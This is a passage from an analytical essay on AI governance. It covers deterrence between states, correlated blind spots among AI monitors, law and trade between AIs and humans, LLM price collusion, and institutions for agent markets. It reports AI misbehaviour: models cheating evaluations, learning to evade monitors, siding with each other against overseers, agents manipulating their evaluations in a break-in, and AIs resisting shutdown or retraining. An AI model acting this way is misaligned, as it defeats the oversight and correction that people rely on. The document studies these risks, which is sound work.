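For MAIM to last, AI projects have to stay vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, points out that security must therefore be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the project. The agenda rates the danger of war as high under both such a standoff and a US national project. It rates the danger of losing control of AI as medium under the standoff and high under the national project, so MAIM might slow AI down without making war less likely.

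Some researchers at RAND would rather reduce the gains from attacking. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, much as the superpowers stabilized their nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

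Resilience works well if the rival is tempted to attack only because it would be easy. If the rival believes that the project will let its enemy dominate it, protecting the project may make an attack more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that once cyberattacks and covert sabotage stop working, a frightened state has only missiles left. Resilience therefore needs to come with assurances that the rival can check, or the commitment problem returns.

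### Deterrence by more than two states

MAIM gives most of the power to the United States and China. Another design, multi-sovereign deterrence, would share it with other states, including European ones. An international body would gather most frontier computing power in a few remote places and supervise how members used it. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could vote to switch off a dangerous project. Individual states could still strike the data centers as a last resort if someone took control of the international body.

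European states could start with a coalition of the willing. France and Britain have nuclear weapons and are on better terms with the United States and China than those two countries are with each other. They could warn both, in deliberately general terms, that they would respond if either automated AI research outside a shared system. They would begin with trade restrictions and cyberattacks, and use missiles only if everything else failed.

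Having more states able to intervene makes it harder for two powers to protect each other's dangerous projects, but it could also lead to more false alarms. Suppose ten states each have a 2% chance in a given year of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, and their mistakes are independent. If any state can attack alone, there is an 18% chance of at least one mistaken attack. If three have to agree, the chance is below 0.1%. Requiring agreement would reduce the risk by less if the states relied on the same intelligence, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

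European threats might also be hard to believe. France would be threatening the United States, an ally with a much larger nuclear arsenal, and Fearon's auction would favor France only if France cared more about the outcome. A warning might still influence opinion in Washington, but the United States would have to give up a large lead in computing power to join.

### Whether a state gains by racing

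These threats seem necessary because many people assume each state wants to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing isn't in any state's interest, even if its leaders care nothing about the rest of the world. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind, then change two of the payoffs. The table shows one state's payoffs.

| | Supporters' view: rival holds back | Supporters' view: rival races | Revised view: rival holds back | Revised view: rival races |
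|---|---|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A mutual race is less beneficial to both sides because it leaves less time for safety research and political agreements, and makes developers less able to stop when tests reveal a danger. Even if AI were aligned with its makers' goals, a preventive war or deliberate misuse could still occur.

Winning an AI race may not let a state dominate its rivals, which reduces the benefit of racing alone. A small lead might not be enough, and a rival could erase it by stealing the model. AI companies' security was generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale, on which only level five can withstand the most determined state attackers. An explosive acceleration in AI research could create a bigger lead, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI.

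The revised payoffs don't by themselves favor restraint. A state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races. Restraint can be the better choice only if a state's decision affects its rival's, so that holding back makes the rival much more likely to do the same. Suppose the rival would hold back 80% of the time if the state held back, but only 20% of the time if it raced. Holding back would then be worth 2.4 on average and racing 1.4. If the rival would hold back half the time whatever the state did, holding back would be worth 1.5 and racing 2.

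Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They argued in July 2025 that no true race to AGI was under way, partly because governments were investing little in frontier models. A government that now believes its rival is racing could accept their account of the payoffs and still decide to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence a possible temporary measure and prefer cooperation, with ways to verify agreements and punish violations.

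### From missiles to software

The commitment problem applies to AI as well as to armies, because it doesn't depend on what kind of weapon shifts the balance of power. The size of the shift is less certain. A new model can spread quickly to thousands of computers, but a new weapon still needs factories, parts and trained soldiers. Fearon therefore expects a delay between an AI's ideas and their military use, which would give rivals time to respond. A software lead might produce the slow shift in the example rather than the fast one. Cyberweapons are an exception, since they need no factories.

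Copying can also shrink a lead, because a state with enough chips can run a stolen model. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney counted theft as a kind of maiming attack for this reason. In the two-year example, theft could keep A's chances above 40% and make war unnecessary. But someone else might then steal the model from the thief, and a balance between two states doesn't restrain a terrorist group with a copy.

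Deterrence by sabotage transfers less well to AI. Unlike a missile that explodes in its silo, a model can survive in a backup after its data center burns down. The attacker can destroy the chips, which CSET describes as expensive and tied to a few places, but not the knowledge of how to train the model. As algorithms improve, the same chips can also do more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence could delay the most advanced AI but probably not stop it permanently. MIRI would set the threshold earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, where a rival has physical targets to count and destroy. That would make the threat more practical but also hold back many harmless uses of AI.

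Nuclear deterrence also assumes that weapons stay where their owners put them until someone gives an order, but a sufficiently capable AI might act without orders. A state can threaten another government to make it stop a project, but the threat is of little use once that government has lost control of its AI.

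## Whether AI systems from different makers would check one another

Other AI systems might be able to stop one that had escaped its government's control. Some people hope that if several makers build powerful AI, the systems will restrain one another and so protect people. Naam's case for plural AI rests partly on a similar hope. It can mean three things:

- **Reporting:** one AI system finds another's errors or misconduct and tells people.
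- **Deterrence:** each AI system holds back because its rivals would resist or retaliate.
- **Shared law:** AI systems and people live under the same rules, and most of the powerful systems help to enforce them.

AI systems could check one another through reporting, deterrence or shared law, and each depends on different conditions. Reporting works only if the systems have different weaknesses, because even rival systems could overlook the same flaw in a piece of code. Deterrence works only if the systems are similar in strength and have conflicting aims. Shared law requires that enough powerful systems have a reason to uphold people's rights.

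### What three checkers can miss

Suppose three AI systems inspect the work of a fourth, and each misses 10% of the faults. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of the faults (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if 5% of the faults fall in a blind spot that all three share, together they will miss at least 5%, or fifty times as many. Each would still catch 90% of the faults when tested alone, so a buyer who tested them separately would not discover the shared blind spot. Ten checkers with the same blind spot would also miss at least 5%.

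Correlated failure occurs when several AI systems fail on the same case for a shared reason, so one can't correct another. The danger is greater if the system they are checking is trying to hide something, because it can look for their shared blind spot and put its worst faults there.

AI systems from different makers are likely to share blind spots, because developers train them on much of the same public text, with similar designs and methods. Distillation can also pass one model's mistakes directly to another.

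*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. On one public leaderboard, a Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between them. Agreement was higher among models from the same developer, models with the same underlying design, and more accurate models. A buyer who picks the three best models as checkers may therefore get three that make similar mistakes. Some of this agreement may be harmless, since two very accurate models that give the same "wrong" answer may have found a mistake in the answer key.

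Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between pairs of models averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Averaging three equally accurate forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 is about as good as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, it is about as good as averaging 2.1. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these figures may not describe current ones.

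A buyer could try to choose checkers that are less alike. Tieman and Markou (2026) tested a way to do this with 38 models (703 pairs) in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They compressed the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. Compression saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, so two answers with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together than separately. If each of two answers compresses to 100 bytes and the two together compress to 130, their distance is (130 − 100)/100, or 0.3. If they compress to 190 together, it is 0.9. Tieman and Markou also scrambled the order of the bytes in each answer and removed the part of the distance that they could predict from the scrambled versions. The remaining distance reflected how each model put its text together rather than which characters it used.

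The models then answered questions from ten unrelated benchmarks, and Tieman and Markou counted how often both models in a pair gave the same wrong answer. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. How much the models' answers differed in meaning had almost no effect on this score. So choosing models that construct text differently might roughly halve the excess of shared errors, but it wouldn't eliminate it.

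The score probably understates the problem for inspectors. Tieman and Markou estimated chance agreement partly from how often the other 36 models agreed on a wrong answer to the same question. A mistake that nearly every model makes therefore counts partly as chance, even though a second model is least likely to catch that kind of mistake.

### How differently models misbehave

Models differ much more in how often they misbehave as agents. In December 2026, the startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes 25 scenarios in which a model can cheat by getting a high score without really doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On CheatBench, a separate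 test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*.

The ranking also depends on the kind of failure. Two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Attackers succeeded against Argon 2.3% of the time, while Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a 64.7% success rate against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

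These differences are encouraging because they suggest that a maker's choices matter and that one maker's model may be strong where another's is weak. But we can't tell from the published averages whether models fail on the same cases. If Astra and Fable cheated independently, both would cheat in about 0.03% of cases. If Astra cheated only where Fable did too, both would cheat in 0.8% of cases, about 24 times as many. A model that rarely cheats may still be bad at noticing when another model does. To find out how well several checkers work together, a buyer would have to give them all the same planted faults and count how many they all miss.

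A checker must also report what it finds. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that rewarding models for measurable results during training can teach them to evade their monitors. Leading developers all train models this way, so their models could each learn to do this independently. Models also sometimes side with one another rather than with the people who asked them to check.

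### When rival AI systems deter each other

AI systems could deter one another even if none of them were honest with people. In a comment on the economist Robin Hanson's essay *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), one reader argues that people ended thousands of years of oppression by making powerful elites compete, and that many competing AI systems might restrain one another in the same way.

But a balance among the strong doesn't necessarily protect the weak. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept a rough balance by dividing up Poland until nothing was left of it. Suppose people own 12 units of resources and face three equally strong AI systems. If one system tries to take all 12, the other two have a reason to stop it, because it would become stronger than either of them. If each takes 4, the balance is unchanged and none has a reason to object. Deterrence protects people only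 if the AI systems care what happens to people, or if people are strong enough to matter as allies.

AI systems might also find a way to stop competing. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that several AIs could build a single successor that represents all their goals, or merge their minds to avoid a damaging struggle. Countries can't do either, so the history of rivalry between states may make deterrence between AI systems look more durable than it would be.

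### Hanson's argument for law

Hanson thinks people worry too much about whether AIs will share human values. Hanson argues that someone forced to move to another country would care less about the values its people reported in surveys than about being able to prosper there and being safe from theft and violence. Likewise, people should want AIs that are capable and obey the law. If AIs get what they want mainly through trade, it doesn't matter much what they want.

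Hanson compares the later period, when AIs are far more capable than people, to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they depend on the country respecting their property. AIs would need law to keep the peace among themselves. If the same law covered people, their savings could buy them a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich world.

This falls short of what people could have if AIs shared their values. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* points out that trading with the world economy is worth much less than having a world economy devoted to pleasing you. Another of Hanson's readers asks why engineers who can make AIs value obeying the law wouldn't give them other good values too. Hanson's argument is most useful if engineers can't do either, because it then relies on the AIs' own need for order.

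The essay doesn't explain why strong AIs would go on protecting weak humans. Katja Grace's *Might law save us from uncaring AI* proposes a reason. If one powerful AI faced one person, it would take that person's property whenever the property was worth more than the resources needed to take it plus whatever the person could produce. In a large group, law changes this calculation because everyone commits to defending whoever is attacked, so a thief faces the whole group instead of one weak victim.

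Grace gives two reasons why such a commitment might last even among agents with no sympathy for each other. First, a plotter has to recruit agents who together hold most of the power before anyone reports the plot. Second, robbing one minority makes it easier to rob another, and many of the majority's members might belong to the next minority.

The first reason depends on how many independent agents there are. Suppose 1,000 AI systems have equal power and a plotter needs to recruit 500 of the others. If each has an independent 1% chance of reporting the plot, there is only a 0.7% chance that nobody does. If three systems hold nearly all the power, the plotter needs to recruit only one, and the plot has a 99% chance of staying secret. The same is true if the 500 recruits are copies of one model that always make the same decision. Correlated decisions therefore weaken law as well as inspection.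 Today's many millions of AI copies come from perhaps a dozen model families.

The second reason fails if an obvious line separates the group being robbed from everyone else. AIs that robbed only humans would have little reason to fear being robbed next. Grace therefore thinks people would be safer with a wide variety of AIs and human-machine combinations, linked by trade and friendship, and warns strongly against separate laws for humans and AIs.

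### Law that leaves people out

Yudkowsky and Soares think the line between AIs and humans is already obvious. People who respect each other's property don't regard a farmer who takes a hen's eggs as a thief. In the same way, AIs could keep every agreement among themselves while taking what belongs to humans, without seeming less trustworthy to one another.

They also expect AIs to have ways of making agreements that people can't use. AIs might inspect each other's minds for dishonesty, or redesign themselves so that other AIs could see they were trustworthy. Two AIs could also supervise the construction of a third that both trusted. Humans couldn't join such a deal safely, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. Mind inspection would weaken Grace's first reason, since a plotter could check, before revealing anything, whether a possible recruit would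 inform on it.

Hanson could answer that people, unlike hens, start out owning nearly everything and writing the laws. Yudkowsky and Soares respond by imagining a city whose laws give mice most of the property and require the human residents to obey them. The two writers can't say when or how that arrangement would end, but they are confident the humans would soon hold the real power.

These analogies assume that the gap between AIs and people will be as wide as that between people and mice. They are much less relevant to AIs that are only somewhat more capable than people, still depend on human-run factories and power stations, and can't yet read each other's minds. Hanson's argument is more plausible for AIs at that stage, but he also applies it to vastly superior AIs, where Yudkowsky and Soares's reply is strongest.

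### How trade could keep the peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein focus on AIs that are hard to control but not strong enough to defeat humanity without significant losses. They assume that these AIs' goals differ from their owners'. Today an AI is its owner's property, so a company can shut it down or retrain it if a replacement would serve the company better. This gives the AI a reason to resist and, because governments would side with the company, a reason to disable people in general.

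Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs. For humans, "attack" includes shutting AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. The table shows the payoffs with and without the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose.

| | No rights: AIs attack | No rights: AIs hold back | Rights: AIs attack | Rights: AIs trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
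| Humans hold back or trade | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Without rights, each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000. Threatening AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect people to shut them down. A right not to be deleted might help, but only if it made obedience better for the AIs than war. People might also take the right away later.

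Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A treaty between humans and AIs not to attack each other would be worthless, because no court would be left to punish the side that broke it and won. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as some computing power in return for a vaccine. In their model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 bargains each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get from a successful attack. Some evidence from human history suggests that trade discourages violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less violence between the two groups today.

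Rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it. If one side expects an attack, it still does better by attacking, which yields 1,000, than by trading, which yields nothing. If trade is eventually worth 10,000 to each side, a side should choose trade if it thinks the other is at least 17% likely to do the same. If trade is worth only 5,001, it has to be 99.9% sure that the other will trade. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be very large, and think that granting rights would itself signal that people intended to cooperate.

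In the model, a bargain in the distant future is also worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more bargains were needed. This is true only if the discount is small. If each bargain is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, less than the 5,000 gained by attacking. With these payoffs, bargaining is better only if the discount is below 0.06% per bargain. That may be realistic if bargains happen every few seconds, but not if either side thinks the peace might soon collapse. The model also keeps the prize for attacking fixed, although in reality there would be more to seize as both sides grew richer.

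### Whether people would have anything to sell

For trade to continue, people must have something that AIs want. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might still have something to offer even if AIs were better at every task. They give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. An AI that wanted to discover prime numbers might similarly hire people to maintain its computers so that it could use all its computing power for mathematics.

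An AI gains by hiring people only if they don't use up whatever it is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring them. But they need energy, so an AI short of energy might prefer to let them starve.

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion about trade. Its model has two powerful AIs and two less capable humans. For any buyer, a dollar spent on either AI's products brings more benefit than a dollar spent on either human's, so the AIs buy only from themselves and each other. If the humans bought from the AIs, their money would never come back. A person who started with $100 and spent 10% of what was left on AI products each month would have about $35 after ten months and 52 cents after fifty. In the long run the humans do better by trading only with each other, so in every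 equilibrium the AIs bring them no economic benefit.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The total amount of money is fixed, and each agent always spends the same share of its money on each seller. Cai and colleagues also use a single number to represent what each seller offers each buyer, instead of modeling separate goods such as vaccines and computer maintenance. That simplification excludes the lawyer's reason for hiring the accountant, so the model doesn't refute Salib and Goldstein. It doesn't refute Hanson either, because his retirees could live on investment returns and the model has no investments.

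The humans in the model are no worse off than if the AIs didn't exist, because the AIs never use force. But in Salib and Goldstein's model, peace is better than war because of the gains from trade. If both models were right about their part of the problem, AIs that had no use for human products would be free to attack.

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI that could win a war with little loss to itself and had no use for human work, and that an AI could use its rights to grow until it reached that point. To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on AIs improving their own abilities without human oversight.

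Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player in their game. They think this may be realistic, because millions of copies with identical goals might act together. Their case for peace therefore doesn't depend on AI systems from different makers restraining one another, and it isn't evidence that they would.

### Harm that no single system intends

Even AI systems that reported every offense and obeyed every law could cause a disaster together. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) describes several ways AI could lead to human extinction without any single person or system being the cause. Critch focuses on processes that continue in much the same way whichever agents carry them out, such as wars and economies. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains that one can learn more about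 such a failure from a market's structure, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, than from the behavior of particular firms.

In one of Critch's stories, automated companies supply each other with materials, machines and electricity until they no longer need anything from outside their network. Competition rewards whichever companies produce the most, so replacing one of them changes little.

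Suppose a river can safely lose 10% of its water, and 20 automated factories each have permission to take 1%. An AI inspector at each factory would correctly report that the factory was obeying the law, but together the factories would take twice the safe amount. More inspectors, or more varied ones, wouldn't help unless someone had the job of adding up the total and the power to limit it.

One objection to Critch's story is that a company whose AI served its shareholders could join the network, produce just as efficiently and still use its profits to benefit them. If every company did this, it is unclear what would harm shareholders. But people who own no shares would not have this protection, and shareholders might be unable to prevent damage to a river that no company owns.

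## Rules for populations of interacting AI systems

The automated factories that overused the river each obeyed the law, but no rule covered their combined use. Several researchers now propose rules for the combined behavior of AI agents, which buy, sell, negotiate or do research for their owners with little supervision. They think making each agent safe doesn't determine how a group of them will behave.

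### How obedient agents raise prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two language models set prices for two competing firms. Each model received both firms' past prices and its own sales. Its instructions were to maximize its firm's long-term profit, and they didn't tell it to cooperate, avoid price wars or punish a rival for cutting prices. The models couldn't send each other messages and had no information that the competitor was also a computer, but they quickly reached prices well above the competitive level.

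Suppose two shops each earn $10 a day at the competitive price and $15 at a higher one. A shop that undercuts the other earns $22 for one day, but then its rival cuts its price too and both go back to earning $10. Over two days, undercutting earns $32 and keeping the price high earns $30. Over three days, the totals are $42 and $45. An agent that plans at least three days ahead and expects retaliation will therefore keep its price high, which does what its owner asked but makes customers pay more.

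The language models behaved similarly, tending to answer a low price with low prices of their own for several rounds. To test whether reasoning about avoiding price wars contributed to higher prices, Fish and colleagues rewound some sessions and replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage on that subject from another session. The model then set substantially higher prices than without the change.

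Small differences in the instructions also mattered. One version repeated that the firm wanted long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to a monopolist's. A regulator reading the first version would have found no request to collude. The main results also held with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and when the two firms used different kinds of pricing agent.

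Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites a study of German petrol stations, which began using pricing algorithms in 2017.

Groups of agents can also develop aims that nobody gave them. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work and organized efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. About 700 of them took part in the break-in.

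### Identity and records

A person cheated by an AI agent needs to know which agent it was and who is responsible for it. Governments took a long time to build systems for identifying people and companies, and AI agents have no equivalent yet. Hadfield and Koh note that the Qin dynasty imposed surnames on its population as early as the 4th century BCE, partly to collect taxes, and that companies today must register before they can sue or be sued in a state's courts.

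*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents carry digital credentials. For example, a marketplace could sign a statement that a seller's agent had completed 500 sales, and a buyer's agent could check the signature before trading with the agent. The credential would be only as trustworthy as the marketplace. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that broke the rules, and the law could ban trade with unregistered agents. If a scheme gave each person's agent an equal budget, owners would also have to prove that they were real and distinct people, so that no one could claim many budgets under false names.

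It is less clear how long a record should last. An agent has a reason to keep its promises if future trading partners can see whether it kept earlier ones. But a permanent record could exclude an agent because of one accident, or send most business to a few agents with long histories. Hadfield and Koh cite models in which erasing some records makes trade work better. They also cite one in which cooperation between long-lived players always breaks down if the players can manipulate their own records, which is a good reason to have someone other than the agent keep them.

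### Liability

The simplest rule would register every AI agent to a person or company that is responsible for everything the agent does. But the law rarely holds people responsible for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and it usually holds employers liable only for what employees do within the authority they were given. If an owner tells an agent to make a million dollars, it is hard to say what lies outside the agent's authority. Hadfield and Koh therefore expect that AI agents will need new liability rules.

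Alternatively, an agent could own assets that a court could seize, which would require some of the legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. The law would probably have to set a minimum amount, because otherwise an owner could leave a risky agent with almost nothing for its victims to claim.

Neither rule deals easily with the two pricing agents, because each one's behavior looks innocent on its own. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as the law treats a corporation. A court would then have to decide whether the agents of two rival shops formed a group when neither owner knew about it, and how to divide the damages. Owners would at least have a reason to find out how their agents behave around others. Fish and colleagues quote a Justice Department official as saying, "'The model did it' is not compliance," and American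 antitrust officials already expect companies to find this out.

### Markets with limited access to the human economy

Even with clear liability, agents can do a lot of damage before a case reaches court. In the flash crash of 2010, stocks lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and automated trading probably made the fall worse. Tomašev and colleagues want to keep such failures from spreading by having agents trade in a "sandbox economy", a set of digital markets partly separated from the human economy. Agents could use their own currency, and people could oversee its exchange for ordinary money. A crash would still hurt anyone who held the currency, but it would be less likely to spread to banks and pensions.

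A market of AI agents can't be completely separated from the outside world, because a market that never affected anything outside it would be useless. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests controlling the points of contact. Agents would get outside information only through approved channels, and people would check payments, code and messages before these took effect outside the market.

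This second paper also considers what groups of agents can do. In one of its examples, an agent coordinates three others to produce a financial report. One finds company filings, another extracts the figures and the third analyzes them. No single agent could produce the report, so testing each agent separately would miss what the group can do. Tomašev and colleagues think AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents, and that nobody might notice at first. They recommend tracking the hardest tasks that groups can complete. They would also combine market design, safety measures for each agent, monitoring and regulation, but they recognize that these layers protect well only if they don't tend to fail together.

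People can't check every transaction if agents trade thousands of times a second. *Virtual Agent Economies* therefore proposes three tiers of oversight. AI overseers monitor every transaction, automated adjudicators freeze suspicious ones and collect evidence, and human experts decide the hardest cases. Suppose agents make a million trades a day, the overseers flag 1,000 and the adjudicators settle 95% of those. The experts then review only 50. But if 100 of the million trades are fraudulent and the overseers miss a fifth of them, 20 frauds a day go through without reaching a human reviewer.

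No single company or government decides how separate agents' markets are from the human economy. A platform that isolated its agents might lose customers to one that let them trade freely, much as a developer that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without coordination, agents will trade throughout the human economy. They recommend starting with supervised trials, such as letting agents manage a university's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles.

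### A written ban and an enforced one

Another approach is to publish rules for agents and penalize agents that break them. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the rules need enforcement from outside the agent, because a capable model may ignore its instructions when they conflict with its goal. The paper proposes a "governance graph", which lists the statuses an agent can have, such as good standing, warned, fined or suspended, and what changes its status.

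Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. Two firms, each run by a language model, sell the same two products. Each firm can make one product more cheaply than its rival, and in every round it decides how much of each to make. The setup comes from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which language models divided the market between them without instructions or direct communication.

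In that earlier study, a product's price in dollars was 100 minus half the total quantity produced, and each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50. If each firm responds to the other in the most profitable way, it makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less and 27 of the other. The price is about $63, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only the product that costs it less and limits output to 60 units, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800.

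Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. In the first, there were no rules against collusion. In the second, the models' instructions included a ban on coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production, with a warning that someone might be monitoring them. In the third, a program monitored the firms' output, issued warnings, fined firms 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend a firm from the market. A firm could regain good standing by changing its behavior.

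The researchers then scored each run from 0, for no sign of collusion, to 4, for severe collusion.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban alone barely changed the average collusion score. The score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with two copies of Grok-4 Fast, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two copies of GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement lowered the score in all six pairings. In this market, pairs from different makers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, so mixing makers gave no protection.

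In theory, a penalty deters collusion if the penalty times the chance of detection is at least as large as the gain. At the earlier study's prices, each firm gains $356 a round by dividing the market. A 35% fine on $1,800 is $630, which is enough if the chance of detection is above 56%. A 75% fine is enough if the chance is above 26%.

The result is encouraging, but there are several reasons for caution:

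- The threat of penalties rarely prevented violations altogether. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines.
- Models under the enforced rules received a notice every round that gave their status and advised them to diversify. Some of the improvement may have come from this advice rather than from the fines.
- The score measures how the firms divided the market, not what customers paid. In the earlier study, firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. By the formula, the price would then be $57.50, lower than the $63 from ordinary competition.
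- A model could learn to stay just within the limits. Before lifting a penalty, the program checked a measure of market concentration, and a firm with 77% of a product's sales could pass that check.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds and that a two-firm market leaves out much of what happens in real markets.

### Separating those who act from those who judge

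In this experiment, one program checked the firms for signs of collusion and another applied the published penalties, so the firms didn't judge their own conduct. Neither program needed a language model, because the firms' output is easy to count. The quality of a scientific paper is much harder to measure, so a journal for AI researchers might need agents to judge other agents' work.

Törnberg, of the University of Amsterdam, uses this case to illustrate seven principles drawn from research on human institutions.

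| Principle | What it could mean for AI agents that do science |
|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others' papers |
| Accountable authority | Editors keep their position only if they perform well, and authors can appeal |
| Separate functions | Whether a finding is sound and how much attention it deserves are separate decisions |
| Independent judgment | Reviewers from different operators and model families give opinions before seeing each other's |
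| Criticism and correction | Agents earn rewards for checking published work, and corrections reach later papers that relied on it |
| Human direction | People choose the goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods |
| Learning and adaptation | People test different rules and revise them |

Under the principle of reciprocal contributions, an operator whose agents submit papers to a journal owes it reviews in proportion, so it couldn't swamp the journal without taking on more reviewing. If every paper needs three reviews, an operator whose agents submit 1,000 papers would owe 3,000 reviews. But its agents might write careless reviews, or agree with other agents to approve each other's papers. Törnberg suggests that the journal could have the reviews reviewed.

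The principles can also conflict. Public records help people hold agents to account, but they may also help agents coordinate. The pricing agents, for instance, could punish price cuts only because they could see each other's prices.

Törnberg runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents that puts five of the principles into practice. Törnberg presents it as an illustration and reports no comparison with other arrangements. Törnberg's larger proposal is to give matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules. This would be an advantage over studying human institutions, because researchers can't rerun a country's history with one law changed.

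### Agents that people can copy, merge and roll back

Institutions for AI agents don't have to resemble human ones. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) points out that human institutions suit participants who have private minds, have to learn skills rather than copy them, and each remain one person throughout life. None of this has to be true of software. If an agent owes $100 and its owner copies it, the copy might owe another $100, share the original debt, or owe nothing.

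Gurney and Morstatter simulated a market in which 16 route-planning agents each had one copy, and eight customers offered 64 tasks. They tried three rules:

- **New supplier:** the copy becomes an independent business that owns its skill and keeps its earnings.
- **Licensed skill:** the copy is not a participant. A temporary worker uses the skill for one task and disappears, and the original owner gets paid.
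- **Successor:** the copy inherits the original's commitments but not its money. The two share a duty, and whichever performs it gets paid.

Under all three rules, the software completed the same tasks by the same routes at the same times. The market had 40 participants under the first and third rules but 24 under the second, and who owned the skills and who owed the work depended on the rule. An investigator with a perfect log of the software's actions still couldn't tell who was liable. The law would have to establish what copying means before anyone could use records to settle a dispute.

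Every task in the simulation succeeded, so it didn't test what happens when a copy fails to perform an inherited duty. Gurney and Morstatter also say that the simulation shows nothing about efficiency or incentives. They leave open how to treat agents that are merged or rolled back to an earlier version. An agent rolled back to before it signed a contract would have no memory of its promise, and a banned agent might escape its record by merging with one in good standing.

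One answer, which Törnberg recommends, is to attach duties to the person or company operating the agent, because an operator can't escape a debt by restoring a backup. This solution is fairly traditional, and Gurney and Morstatter accept that a search for new institutions may keep leading back to familiar ones.

### AI as a fourth actor

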